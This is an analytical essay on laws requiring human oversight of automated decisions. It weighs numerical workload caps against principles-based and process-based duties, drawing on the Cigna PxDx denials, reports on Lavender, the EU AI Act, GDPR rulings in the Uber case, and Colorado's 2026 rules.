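# Numerical limits, principles and process duties in the law of human oversight of AI

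## What oversight laws ask of human reviewers, and the kinds of limit a law can set

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that an authorised person monitors, reviews, corrects or stops an automated system. The European Union and a number of US states have passed laws that require some form of it for decisions on matters such as jobs, credit, medical care and public benefits. These laws often specify the powers and training an overseer must have, but they seldom limit the overseer's workload, so a reviewer with full authority to reject a recommendation may have no time to read it. To address this, a legislature could set a numerical limit on workload, require effective review and let regulators and courts judge each case, or require every organisation to set its own limits and keep records that show whether it keeps to them.

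### A reviewer with one minute per claim

A benefits agency might use an AI system that recommends granting or refusing each claim. The system sends one employee 420 recommendations a day, and she must approve or reject every one before the agency acts. She has seven hours, or one minute per claim. A proper check, with the claimant's payslips and medical letters open beside the recommendation, might take four minutes.

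Her oversight capacity is the amount of automated output that she can review in a given time at a stated quality. At the four-minute standard it is 105 claims a day. At the standard of a quick glance it is 420, and the agency has no problem at all, so a capacity figure means little until someone has fixed the quality that goes with it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that AI-written submissions may swamp, puts the condition as an inequality:

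V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. In the benefits agency, V × L is 1,680 minutes and C is 420, so the time available covers a quarter of the work. The employee can check one claim in four properly and pass the rest without checking them, or she can spend a quarter of the required time on each claim.

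Naito offers the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and L is the difficult term because it varies from case to case. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes far less of an examiner's time than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references, yet each counts as one application. The time a single file takes also depends on the decision, because Naito counts the action that follows a judgement, such as drafting a reasoned rejection, as part of the load. If the benefits employee can approve with a click but must write a paragraph to reject, approving is also the quickest way to clear the queue.

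Nominal review, in which a person approves outputs without examining them, can be hard to spot from outside because only the errors that reviewers catch come to anyone's notice. In Naito's algebra, if V is the number of outputs in each period, p the chance that an output contains an error and d the chance that the reviewer catches it, then Vpd errors are noticed and Vp(1 − d) slip through. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the system is wrong on 5% of claims, or 21 a day, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors with four minutes per claim but 20% with one minute. An office with enough staff finds about 17 of the 21 errors and a hurried office finds about 4, so a manager who only counts corrections would conclude that the hurried office has the better AI system.

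Lack of time is only one reason human review can become nominal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices had the power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. The advisers had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A cap on cases would have given the advisers more time, but it would not have stopped managers from forbidding overrides.

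Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It overlaps with nominal review, but a reviewer can show it even when examining a case fairly closely. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites another trial, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Time pressure can make the bias worse, so a lighter workload may well help. It is unlikely to eliminate the bias, because an employee with four minutes per claim can still use that time to look for reasons to agree with the system.

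### Approving each decision, or watching and stepping in

The benefits employee takes part in every decision. Many overseers instead watch a system that acts by itself, and step in when something looks wrong. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first role, usually called "human in the loop", to a gate, where no decision comes out until the person acts. They compare the second, usually called "human on the loop", to a switch, where decisions come out by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

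The two can look similar. On one widely used scale of automation, a computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a computer at level six gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux draw the line between these two levels. The difference matters a good deal for workload. When the reviewer runs out of time, a claim at level five waits in a queue, which is bad for the claimant but visible, while a claim at level six goes through.

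Workload therefore needs a different measure in each role. For someone who approves each case, the number of cases multiplied by the minutes per case is a fair start. For someone who monitors, the number of decisions the system makes in a day may be a poor measure. Their workload probably depends on how many machines or streams they watch, how often these need attention, whether two might need it at once, and how long the watch lasts. Length matters because people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Baum and Laux warn against treating monitoring as the lighter job. Drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, they argue that moving from approving to monitoring changes the mental demands and may make oversight harder, because the person must stay alert without the engagement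 of doing the work.

For some systems neither measure fits. When a car brakes automatically in an emergency, nobody can intervene fast enough, and people can only adjust the settings beforehand. An auditor who reviews last week's decisions can change how the system behaves next week but cannot undo decisions that have already taken effect. The auditor's workload depends on the size of the sample and the depth of the audit.

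Baum and Laux would reserve the term "human oversight" for people in the monitoring role who have the preparation and the means to intervene. On their account, clicking "approve" on everything without judgement does not make an employee an overseer. The wider sense of the term covers both roles, and one person can hold both, such as a driver who chooses the destination and also monitors the automated driving.

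### Six numbers that a law could use

| Kind of limit | Example | Role it mainly fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per period | At most 100 claims per reviewer per day | Approving |
| Minimum time per case | At least three minutes with the file open before approval | Approving |
| Maximum continuous duty | A break after two hours at the monitoring screen | Monitoring, and long approval shifts |
| Machines per supervisor | At most three driverless vehicles per remote supervisor | Monitoring |
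| Reviewers per decision | Two people separately confirm a face match | Approving |
| Minimum error-detection rate | Reviewers catch at least 90% of seeded errors | Both |

The figures in the table are illustrations, but several of these kinds of limit exist in law. US laboratory rules cap how many cell slides one person may screen in a day, and aviation rules cap flight crews' duty hours.

A daily maximum and a minimum time per claim have different effects when some claims are harder than others, even though a limit of 100 claims in a seven-hour day leaves an average of 4.2 minutes for each. Under the daily maximum, the employee may clear 80 easy claims in half an hour and spend the rest of the day on 20 hard ones. This could be the best use of her time, or it could mean she reviews the 80 too hastily. A minimum time forbids this, but it also makes her spend three minutes on a claim that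 needs only one, and she can look at something else until the time is up.

Caseload, time, length of duty, machine ratios and the number of reviewers are inputs, the conditions under which people review, whereas a minimum detection rate sets the result they must achieve. Testers measure that rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the minimum were nine in ten, the agency could keep sending 420 claims a day to one employee as long as she caught that share of seeded errors, but it would be in breach even at 50 a day if she caught fewer.

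*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, includes measures of both inputs and results in its conditions for effective review. For inputs, it compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. For results, it tracks the share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch. As a cruder check on results, it suggests that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its output.

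A result standard is closer to what the public wants from oversight, but applying it requires knowing the right answer to each test case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which proposes safeguards for organisations that run AI agents, points out that testers know the right answer when they construct the case themselves. For a case from the files, someone must first establish the right answer with enough time and resources, and then compare it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. Either way, the test covers only the kinds of failure that the testers already know about.

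### Three ways to write the duty

A numerical limit is a legally binding figure on review work. For example, the law might allow each reviewer at the benefits agency to decide at most 100 claims a day. The agency would then need five reviewers to clear 420 claims in a day, and an inspector would need little more than the log to prove a breach. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge whether an employee reviewed well, but compliance doesn't show that she did. In the context of automated AI research, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because cost or negligence may lead it to leave capacity unused. Similarly, an employee with 100 claims a day has time to read them but may still click through without doing so.

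A principles-based duty states a quality that review must achieve, such as "effective" or "meaningful", and leaves its application to case-by-case judgement. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review, for instance, includes a trained reviewer who considers the relevant available primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. Under that standard, the agency would have to justify the one-minute review itself, including whether the employee opened the payslips and whether anyone could have weighed them in that time. A regulator or court might find 420 claims a day indefensible in one office and acceptable in another where the claims are simple, so the agency cannot be sure in advance whether its reviews meet the standard.

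A process-based duty requires the organisation to assess a risk, set its own limits, monitor the results and correct failures, with records that a regulator can inspect. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, not the one that built it. The agency would time its reviewers on a sample of claims, choose a daily maximum, seed errors into the queue and record the results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* outlines such a routine as good practice. The organisation sets a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. It then tracks approvals per hour, the age of the queue, the rate of overrides and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the system down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers. The agency would breach its legal duty if it never measured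 anything, or if it saw the catch rate fall and did nothing.

Under all three approaches, someone decides how many claims the employee must review, but the approaches differ in who decides and when. The legislature or regulator sets a numerical limit in advance. Under a principles-based duty, the agency chooses the workload and learns later, if anyone complains, whether it was too high. Under a process-based duty, the agency also chooses the workload, but it must give its reasons in advance and revise the figure if the evidence no longer supports it.

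Laws often combine principles, numerical limits and process duties. A statute might require meaningful review, cap the caseload at 150 claims a day as a backstop, and oblige the agency to set a lower cap where its own tests show that one is needed.

### The main AI laws in late 2026

The main AI laws mostly require effective or meaningful oversight and give no general workload figure. Under the EU's AI Act, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and deployers must assign the task to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The Act's one number of the kinds in the table applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This rule doesn't limit how many matches each person handles in a day. According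 to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards meant to fill in the detail are unfinished.

In the United States, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets consumers seek meaningful human review after an adverse decision, but its definition of such review includes no caseload limit or minimum time. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. In August, the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules to implement it. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, surveys human-review laws and bills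 across the country and finds wording that ranges from "involvement" to "significant oversight" and "affirmative review". None of the provisions Khan describes limits a reviewer's caseload. The closest was in an early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure, which would have banned performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting an AI model's recommendations. A later version dropped the ban.

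## The case for fixed numerical limits

Supporters of numerical limits worry about what happens to a reviewer's workload when nobody caps it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organisation can increase the output of an AI system at little cost.
2. It cannot increase reviewer time nearly as cheaply, because that means hiring and training people.
3. It saves money when reviewers go faster, while other people bear much of the cost of the errors they miss.
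4. Under a duty to review "effectively", nobody knows in advance how fast is too fast, and missed errors mostly stay out of sight.
5. Review therefore speeds up until it is nominal, unless the law fixes a point at which the organisation must stop.

There is fairly good evidence that AI makes documents easier to produce. Naito cites a finding that researchers who started using language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. There is also some evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites a study in which patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less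 likely to be valid.

The fourth step is more open to dispute, because a company that feared a large fine might slow its reviewers down even without a numerical limit. Supporters of limits therefore need cases in which people had a duty to review properly but let the review become nominal.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how the US health insurer Cigna denied certain claims. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the two don't match, the system flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said signing off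 a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending four minutes on each claim, the time a proper check took in the benefits agency example, would have taken the director more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

The savings depended on that speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small bill than to contest it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, probably less than a proper review would have cost. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to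 appeal a PxDx denial, so patients would have challenged few of its mistakes.

Cigna's doctors already had a duty to review claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and California's rules call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". A former executive who helped to design Cigna's system said the team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it. By 2023 Cigna had used the system for more than a decade. This is probably the best evidence for a numerical limit. People inside the company saw the problem, but the law was worded loosely enough for its lawyers to approve the system. A minimum of even thirty seconds per denial would have made that approval much harder to justify.

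Cigna disputes the account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna's lawyers told the court that the article was "misleading and inflammatory". In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is certainly much simpler than a modern AI model, and that helps Cigna a little, because a doctor who has checked the list knows which combinations it will reject, which nobody can know about a model whose outputs are hard to predict.

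Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025), in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits. It also held that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the PxDx process, because Cigna had produced unrebutted evidence that it never used PxDx on their claims. But it let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty go ahead. Under the insurance plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court found that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

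The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so it has not found that the 1.2-second figure is accurate. It also did not say how long a doctor must spend on a claim. By August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial date is 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued. An insurer working at the reported pace would deny nearly eight million claims in that time. A statutory minimum would shorten the argument over whether 1.2 seconds was enough, though the court would still need evidence about what the doctors did.

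### Twenty seconds per target

The other much-discussed case is military. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used in Gaza to mark suspected militants as targets. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. According to Meyer's (2024) summary in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, the list reached as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the officers said the military knew the system was only 90% accurate. One source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). An officer quoted in The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* describes doing "dozens of them every day" and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

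If the 90% figure held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants, and checking whether they were male would have caught few of those errors.

The IDF rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Meyer's magazine, Fortune, could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the military used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to IDF systems. Human Rights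 Watch (2024) could not document when, where or how widely the military used the tools, but warned that people tend to over-rely on such systems when under pressure to produce many targets quickly.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a military can have a directive to examine every target while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on each. A required minimum review time, with a log, would at least settle how long the officers spent.

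It matters which number the law limits. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes, so this officer could have stayed well under a limit of 100 cases a day. Only a minimum time per case would have prohibited the practice, and even that might have achieved little. According to the +972 report, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind a recommendation. An officer with ten minutes per case and no duty to open the file could still check only whether the target is male. Civilian AI laws usually would not apply anyway. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

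### When a rule is worth the cost of writing it

The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the general argument for fixed rules in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a judge or regulator gives a standard much of its content afterwards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The rule costs more to write because somebody has to study the roads and choose a figure. The standard costs more to apply because drivers, lawyers and courts must each work out what "excessive" means. The rule is therefore the better investment when the same situation comes up often. In simplified form, it pays when

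n × s > R

where n is the number of times people must apply the law, s is what they save each time by having a definite answer, and R is the extra cost of writing the rule. Suppose the research behind a caseload limit costs $5 million more than drafting the words "effective review", and each organisation that uses AI saves $20,000 in legal advice and testing. The limit pays for itself once more than 250 organisations need it. There is a second benefit, which is that people tend to comply better with a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

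An organisation works out a lawful workload once for each kind of task, and again when the system or the task changes. So n is closer to the number of organisations multiplied by the number of tasks, which is still large but far smaller than the number of AI decisions. Cigna alone made 300,000 denials in two months, so counting every decision would make AI review look like an ideal candidate for a fixed limit.

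The situations must also be similar enough for one answer to fit them all. Denials of health insurance claims on medical grounds probably qualify, because many insurers send similar files to similarly qualified doctors. Claims within one benefits programme probably do too. "High-risk AI" as a whole does not, because no sensible number of minutes covers a chest scan, a job application and a patent. Lawmakers could set a separate figure for each, and Kaplow stresses that a rule can be as complex as lawmakers like, but every extra figure adds to R. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports numbers for particular, well-understood tasks much better than it supports one number for all AI review. It also assumes that a figure lasts long enough to justify the work of setting it. The US limit on cytology slides is a test of that assumption.

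### Limiting what reaches the reviewer

A limit on reviewers' work leaves open what happens to the cases they don't reach. Naito's answer is to restrict the flow of material into review, and the reason lies in how two quantities grow. Let the reviewing load grow by a fraction g each year, compounding, while hiring adds a fixed amount of capacity each year, equal to a fraction a of the starting capacity. If an institution begins with s times the reviewer time it needs, the load catches up with capacity after t years, when

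(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

If an office starts with twice the reviewer time it needs, its load grows by 30% a year and it hires nobody, it is overloaded after 2.6 years. If it adds a tenth of its original staff every year, it lasts about 3.9 years. If it hires nobody but its load grows by only 15% a year, it lasts about five. Hiring delays the overload, but slowing the growth in load delays it longer. Hiring can keep up indefinitely only if the number of reviewers compounds as fast as the load.

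In Naito's design for an institution such as a patent office, software estimates how much work each submission will take by counting features such as claims, pages and references and comparing them with past medians. The institution fixes the total review time for each period, for example 100 hours a week. Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue, and anything that reviewers don't finish carries over to the next period. Submissions that are unusually heavy, or that exceed the submitter's allowance, must first go through a slower route that takes up some of a verified person's time. The paper uses the example of a wait of two hours or more at an office to show that such a route is possible, but doesn't recommend it as it stands. Neither AI nor people judge a submission's content before it enters the queue, because AI would introduce its own errors and people would use up the review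 time that the design is meant to protect.

Because the cap applies to hours, it works even when cases vary. A heavy file uses more of the 100 hours, and the office completes fewer files that week. But an hourly cap is worthless without a required depth of review. Cigna's doctors needed only about 100 hours for two months of denials. Naito requires both and would have each institution derive them from its own records. The institution would plot error rates against daily workload, keep the workload below the point where errors start to rise, and plant errors to check that reviewers still catch them. This procedure resembles a process-based duty as much as it resembles a statutory figure.

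The cap guarantees that reviewers never work more than the set hours, but its drawback is that the backlog grows without limit if more work comes in than they can handle. Naito ran 100,000 simulations with assumed growth rates. In the median run, load first exceeded capacity in year 5 when the institution relied on hiring alone, and in year 8 under the full design. By year 10, half of all demand was beyond capacity even under the full design. If submitters learned to evade the feature count within about six years, the design outlasted hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs. These results follow from the assumed ranges, since no institution has tried the scheme.

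The argument is also limited to cases where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish the right answer, a person or organisation is accountable for mistakes, and anyone may submit material for review. Patent offices, courts and journals meet these conditions. An organisation that reviews the output of its own AI system often does not meet the last one, because it controls how much the system produces. It can therefore prevent its review load from compounding, and it can fix an overload more easily than a patent office can, by slowing the system down.

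Such an organisation can still overwhelm its reviewers, particularly if it runs many AI agents together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026, uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster and on a larger scale than people can meaningfully scrutinise. Adding agents increases both the number of actions to review and the number of messages between agents. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 channels between them and twenty have 190. The information needed to reconstruct a decision may also be scattered across several agents, with no single record of the whole, so each item can take longer to check even as the number of items grows.

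This strengthens the case for some limit but makes a simple caseload figure less useful. A reviewer might approve only ten final results a day, well within any cap, while each result depends on hundreds of steps that no person has seen.

### The missing figure

However, no bill, union demand or scholarly proposal appears to name a figure for AI review, such as a maximum number of decisions per reviewer per day or a minimum number of minutes per decision. The 100 hours a week in Naito's paper is only an example, and Naito says the framework identifies what to measure but does not supply the values. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* leaves each organisation to set the maximum load.

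The closest figures that Naito cites limit how much people may submit. In 2026 arXiv, a server for research papers, limited each submitter to two submissions a month. In 2007 the US Patent and Trademark Office adopted a rule that allowed applicants five independent claims and 25 claims in total as of right. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009. Some regulators have considered ratios of machines to supervisors for vehicles and drones, but these limit a different kind of work.

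Supporters of fixed limits can show that 1.2 seconds is too short, but they have not yet proposed a testable number.

### Whether any figure would be arbitrary

Critics object that any such number would be arbitrary. A reviewer thinks no differently on the 101st case than on the 100th, and a limit that suits simple claims will be too loose for hard ones. Supporters reply that speed limits are arbitrary in the same way. Driving at 56 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 55, yet few people would replace the speed limit with an instruction to drive sensibly.

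The reply answers the complaint about sharp lines, because every limit has a sharp cutoff and people can tolerate it. It answers less well the complaint that nobody knows roughly where the line belongs. Traffic authorities have decades of crash records, and they set different limits for motorways and for streets outside schools. AI review has no comparable data for most tasks. Drivers also have a general duty to slow down in fog, so the comparison supports combining a number with a standard at least as much as it supports using a number alone.

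Supporters can avoid some of the difficulty by setting the number so low that hardly anyone would dispute it. A thirty-second minimum would forbid both the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna and the 20 seconds reported in Gaza, and nobody would need to know whether a good review takes four minutes or six. But the benefits agency in the earlier example, which gives its employee one minute for a four-minute check, would still comply. A three-minute minimum would forbid the agency's practice, but supporters would need measurements to show that three minutes is about right for those claims.

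## The case for principles-based duties

Supporters of principles-based duties doubt that the measurements needed to defend the three-minute minimum would settle much, because they think no single review time is right. Some cases are harder than others, some mistakes harm people far more than others, and AI systems change from one version to the next. A duty to review "effectively" applies across all these differences without amendment.

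### One figure for easy and hard cases

Suppose that three-quarters of the claims at the benefits agency need two minutes each and the rest need ten. The average is still four minutes, and the employee can still check 105 claims properly in a day. A law then requires at least four minutes per claim. She now spends two unnecessary minutes on every easy claim, and if she still gives the hard ones ten, the average rises to 5.5 minutes and she clears 76 claims a day. Claimants wait longer for reviews that are no better. The agency could instead lawfully give every claim exactly four minutes, leaving the hard claims with less than half the time they need. Cutting the minimum to two minutes would end the waste, but it would let the agency rush the hard claims even more.

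Legal theorists call a rule over-inclusive if it restricts harmless conduct and under-inclusive if it permits harmful conduct. The four-minute minimum is both. Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs so that its customers can eat in peace. The ban excludes quiet dogs but does nothing about noisy customers. In Schauer's view, every rule has this problem to some degree, because it targets something easy to observe that only usually accompanies what matters. The four-minute minimum measures how long a file is open, which usually but not always reflects attention.

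A legislature could reduce the misfit by setting more figures. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) compares three ways to keep unsafe pilots out of the cockpit. The government could ban everyone over 60, ban anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, or publish a table that combines many medical and career details. The age limit is easy to apply but removes some safe pilots. The "unreasonable risk" test aims at the right people, but a pilot can't tell how an official will apply it. The table might be both accurate and predictable, but it would take a lot of work to draw up and be awkward to use. For AI review, such a table might list minutes by type of claim, number of documents and the harm from a wrong refusal. But reviewers often discover that a claim is hard only after opening it, so someone would have to do part of the review to find out how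 long it should take.

The table would also go out of date. If a new version of the system makes twice as many errors, a duty of effective review immediately becomes more demanding, at least on paper, while a statutory figure stays the same until someone amends it. Kaplow's argument for fixed rules is weakest when the regulated system changes in this way.

Cigna is a difficult case for this position because a general duty to investigate claims did not prevent reviews that reportedly took 1.2 seconds. Supporters of principles can point out that the court did not need a numerical limit to reject Cigna's reading of its insurance plans, but the ruling came more than a decade after Cigna began using the system. How well a principle works depends on its wording and enforcement, and recent laws differ a lot on both.

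### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about design. It binds the provider, the company that builds a high-risk system, which must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

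- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

A provider can build all of these abilities into software whose users have a minute per claim. The deployer decides whether they have longer. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the "necessary support".

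A regulator acting against an overloaded office would probably rely on the words "necessary support", since a reviewer without enough time hardly has the support they need. The deployer would respond that the same article preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures. A numerical limit may also arise indirectly, because the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures and deployers must follow those instructions. If a provider wrote "allow at least four minutes per claim", it would create something close to a binding minimum for its customers, though it has little commercial reason to tell them that its product needs more staff.

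The Act's one number, the two-person rule for biometric matches in Article 14(5), doesn't specify how long each person must spend on a match. At the illustrative catch rates from the benefits agency, two unhurried reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would let through 4% of wrong matches (0.2 × 0.2), assuming their misses are unrelated. Under the same assumption, two hurried reviewers who each catch 20% would let through 64%. The hurried pair would comply with the rule, but a single unhurried reviewer, who would let through only 20%, would not.

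Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will read these articles, because the 2026 amendments postponed them. The delay is 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and a year, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. EU data protection law has applied since 2018, so it provides better evidence of how courts handle a word like "meaningful".

### Uber's risk team

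Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, with some exceptions. An organisation can therefore avoid the article by putting a person in the process. The EU's data protection authorities have issued guidance to prevent token involvement. Under that guidance, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

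Drivers from the UK and Portugal tested this against Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber replied that a specialist risk team had investigated, and that two of its members had to agree before a driver lost an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this and held that the decisions were not solely automated. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown the employees' part to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not spoken to the drivers in person or explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had.

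The appeal ruling is good evidence that a court can recognise nominal review without a numerical limit. On Uber's account, the company would have met a rule requiring two reviewers. It might also have met a minimum review time if the employees had kept the files open for long enough. The court considered whether any employee had influenced the outcome, and Uber could not prove that one had.

The same litigation also shows the drawbacks of a principle. Two courts applied the same words to the same company's process and reached opposite conclusions, and the drivers, who had sued in 2020, did not get the second decision until 2023.

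### The UK's version

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which have applied since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act is more permissive than the EU's rule. Organisations may make most significant decisions solely by automated means, as long as they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

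The UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection gives more detail about what reviewers should do. They should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated. The guidance sets no caseload limit or minimum review time, but ministers could add one under the 2025 Act, which lets them make regulations stating which kinds of case do or do not involve meaningful human involvement. They could, for instance, exclude any decision that a person approved in under thirty seconds.

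### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 applies to a tool only if the tool "materially influences" a decision about a person's job, credit, housing, insurance or a similar matter. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The Act has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. An employer whose recruiter makes the final choice might still argue that the law does not apply, but the rules that the Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026 require the employer to prove it.

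Staney (2026) quotes Colorado's adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Colorado presumes that an output influenced the decision if it ranked, scored, classified or recommended a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that whoever decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the authority and expertise for the task. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

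In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence of the manager's own review would probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else could not rebut it.

The reference to time is a late addition. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two versions of the test, and neither listed the decision-maker's time among the evidence. Adding it makes workload legally relevant without setting a numerical limit. An employer will struggle to show that its recruiters had time for an independent review if it allows ten seconds per candidate, but probably not if it allows twenty minutes.

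But the employer has no duty to allow that time. The presumption only decides whether the Act covers the tool. An employer with ten-second reviews can concede that the score mattered. It then owes applicants a notice, an explanation if it rejects them, and a chance to ask for human review. Colorado permits decisions with no human involvement. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, included model notices stating that an automated system was "the sole basis" for a decision.

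### Review on request, if it is commercially reasonable

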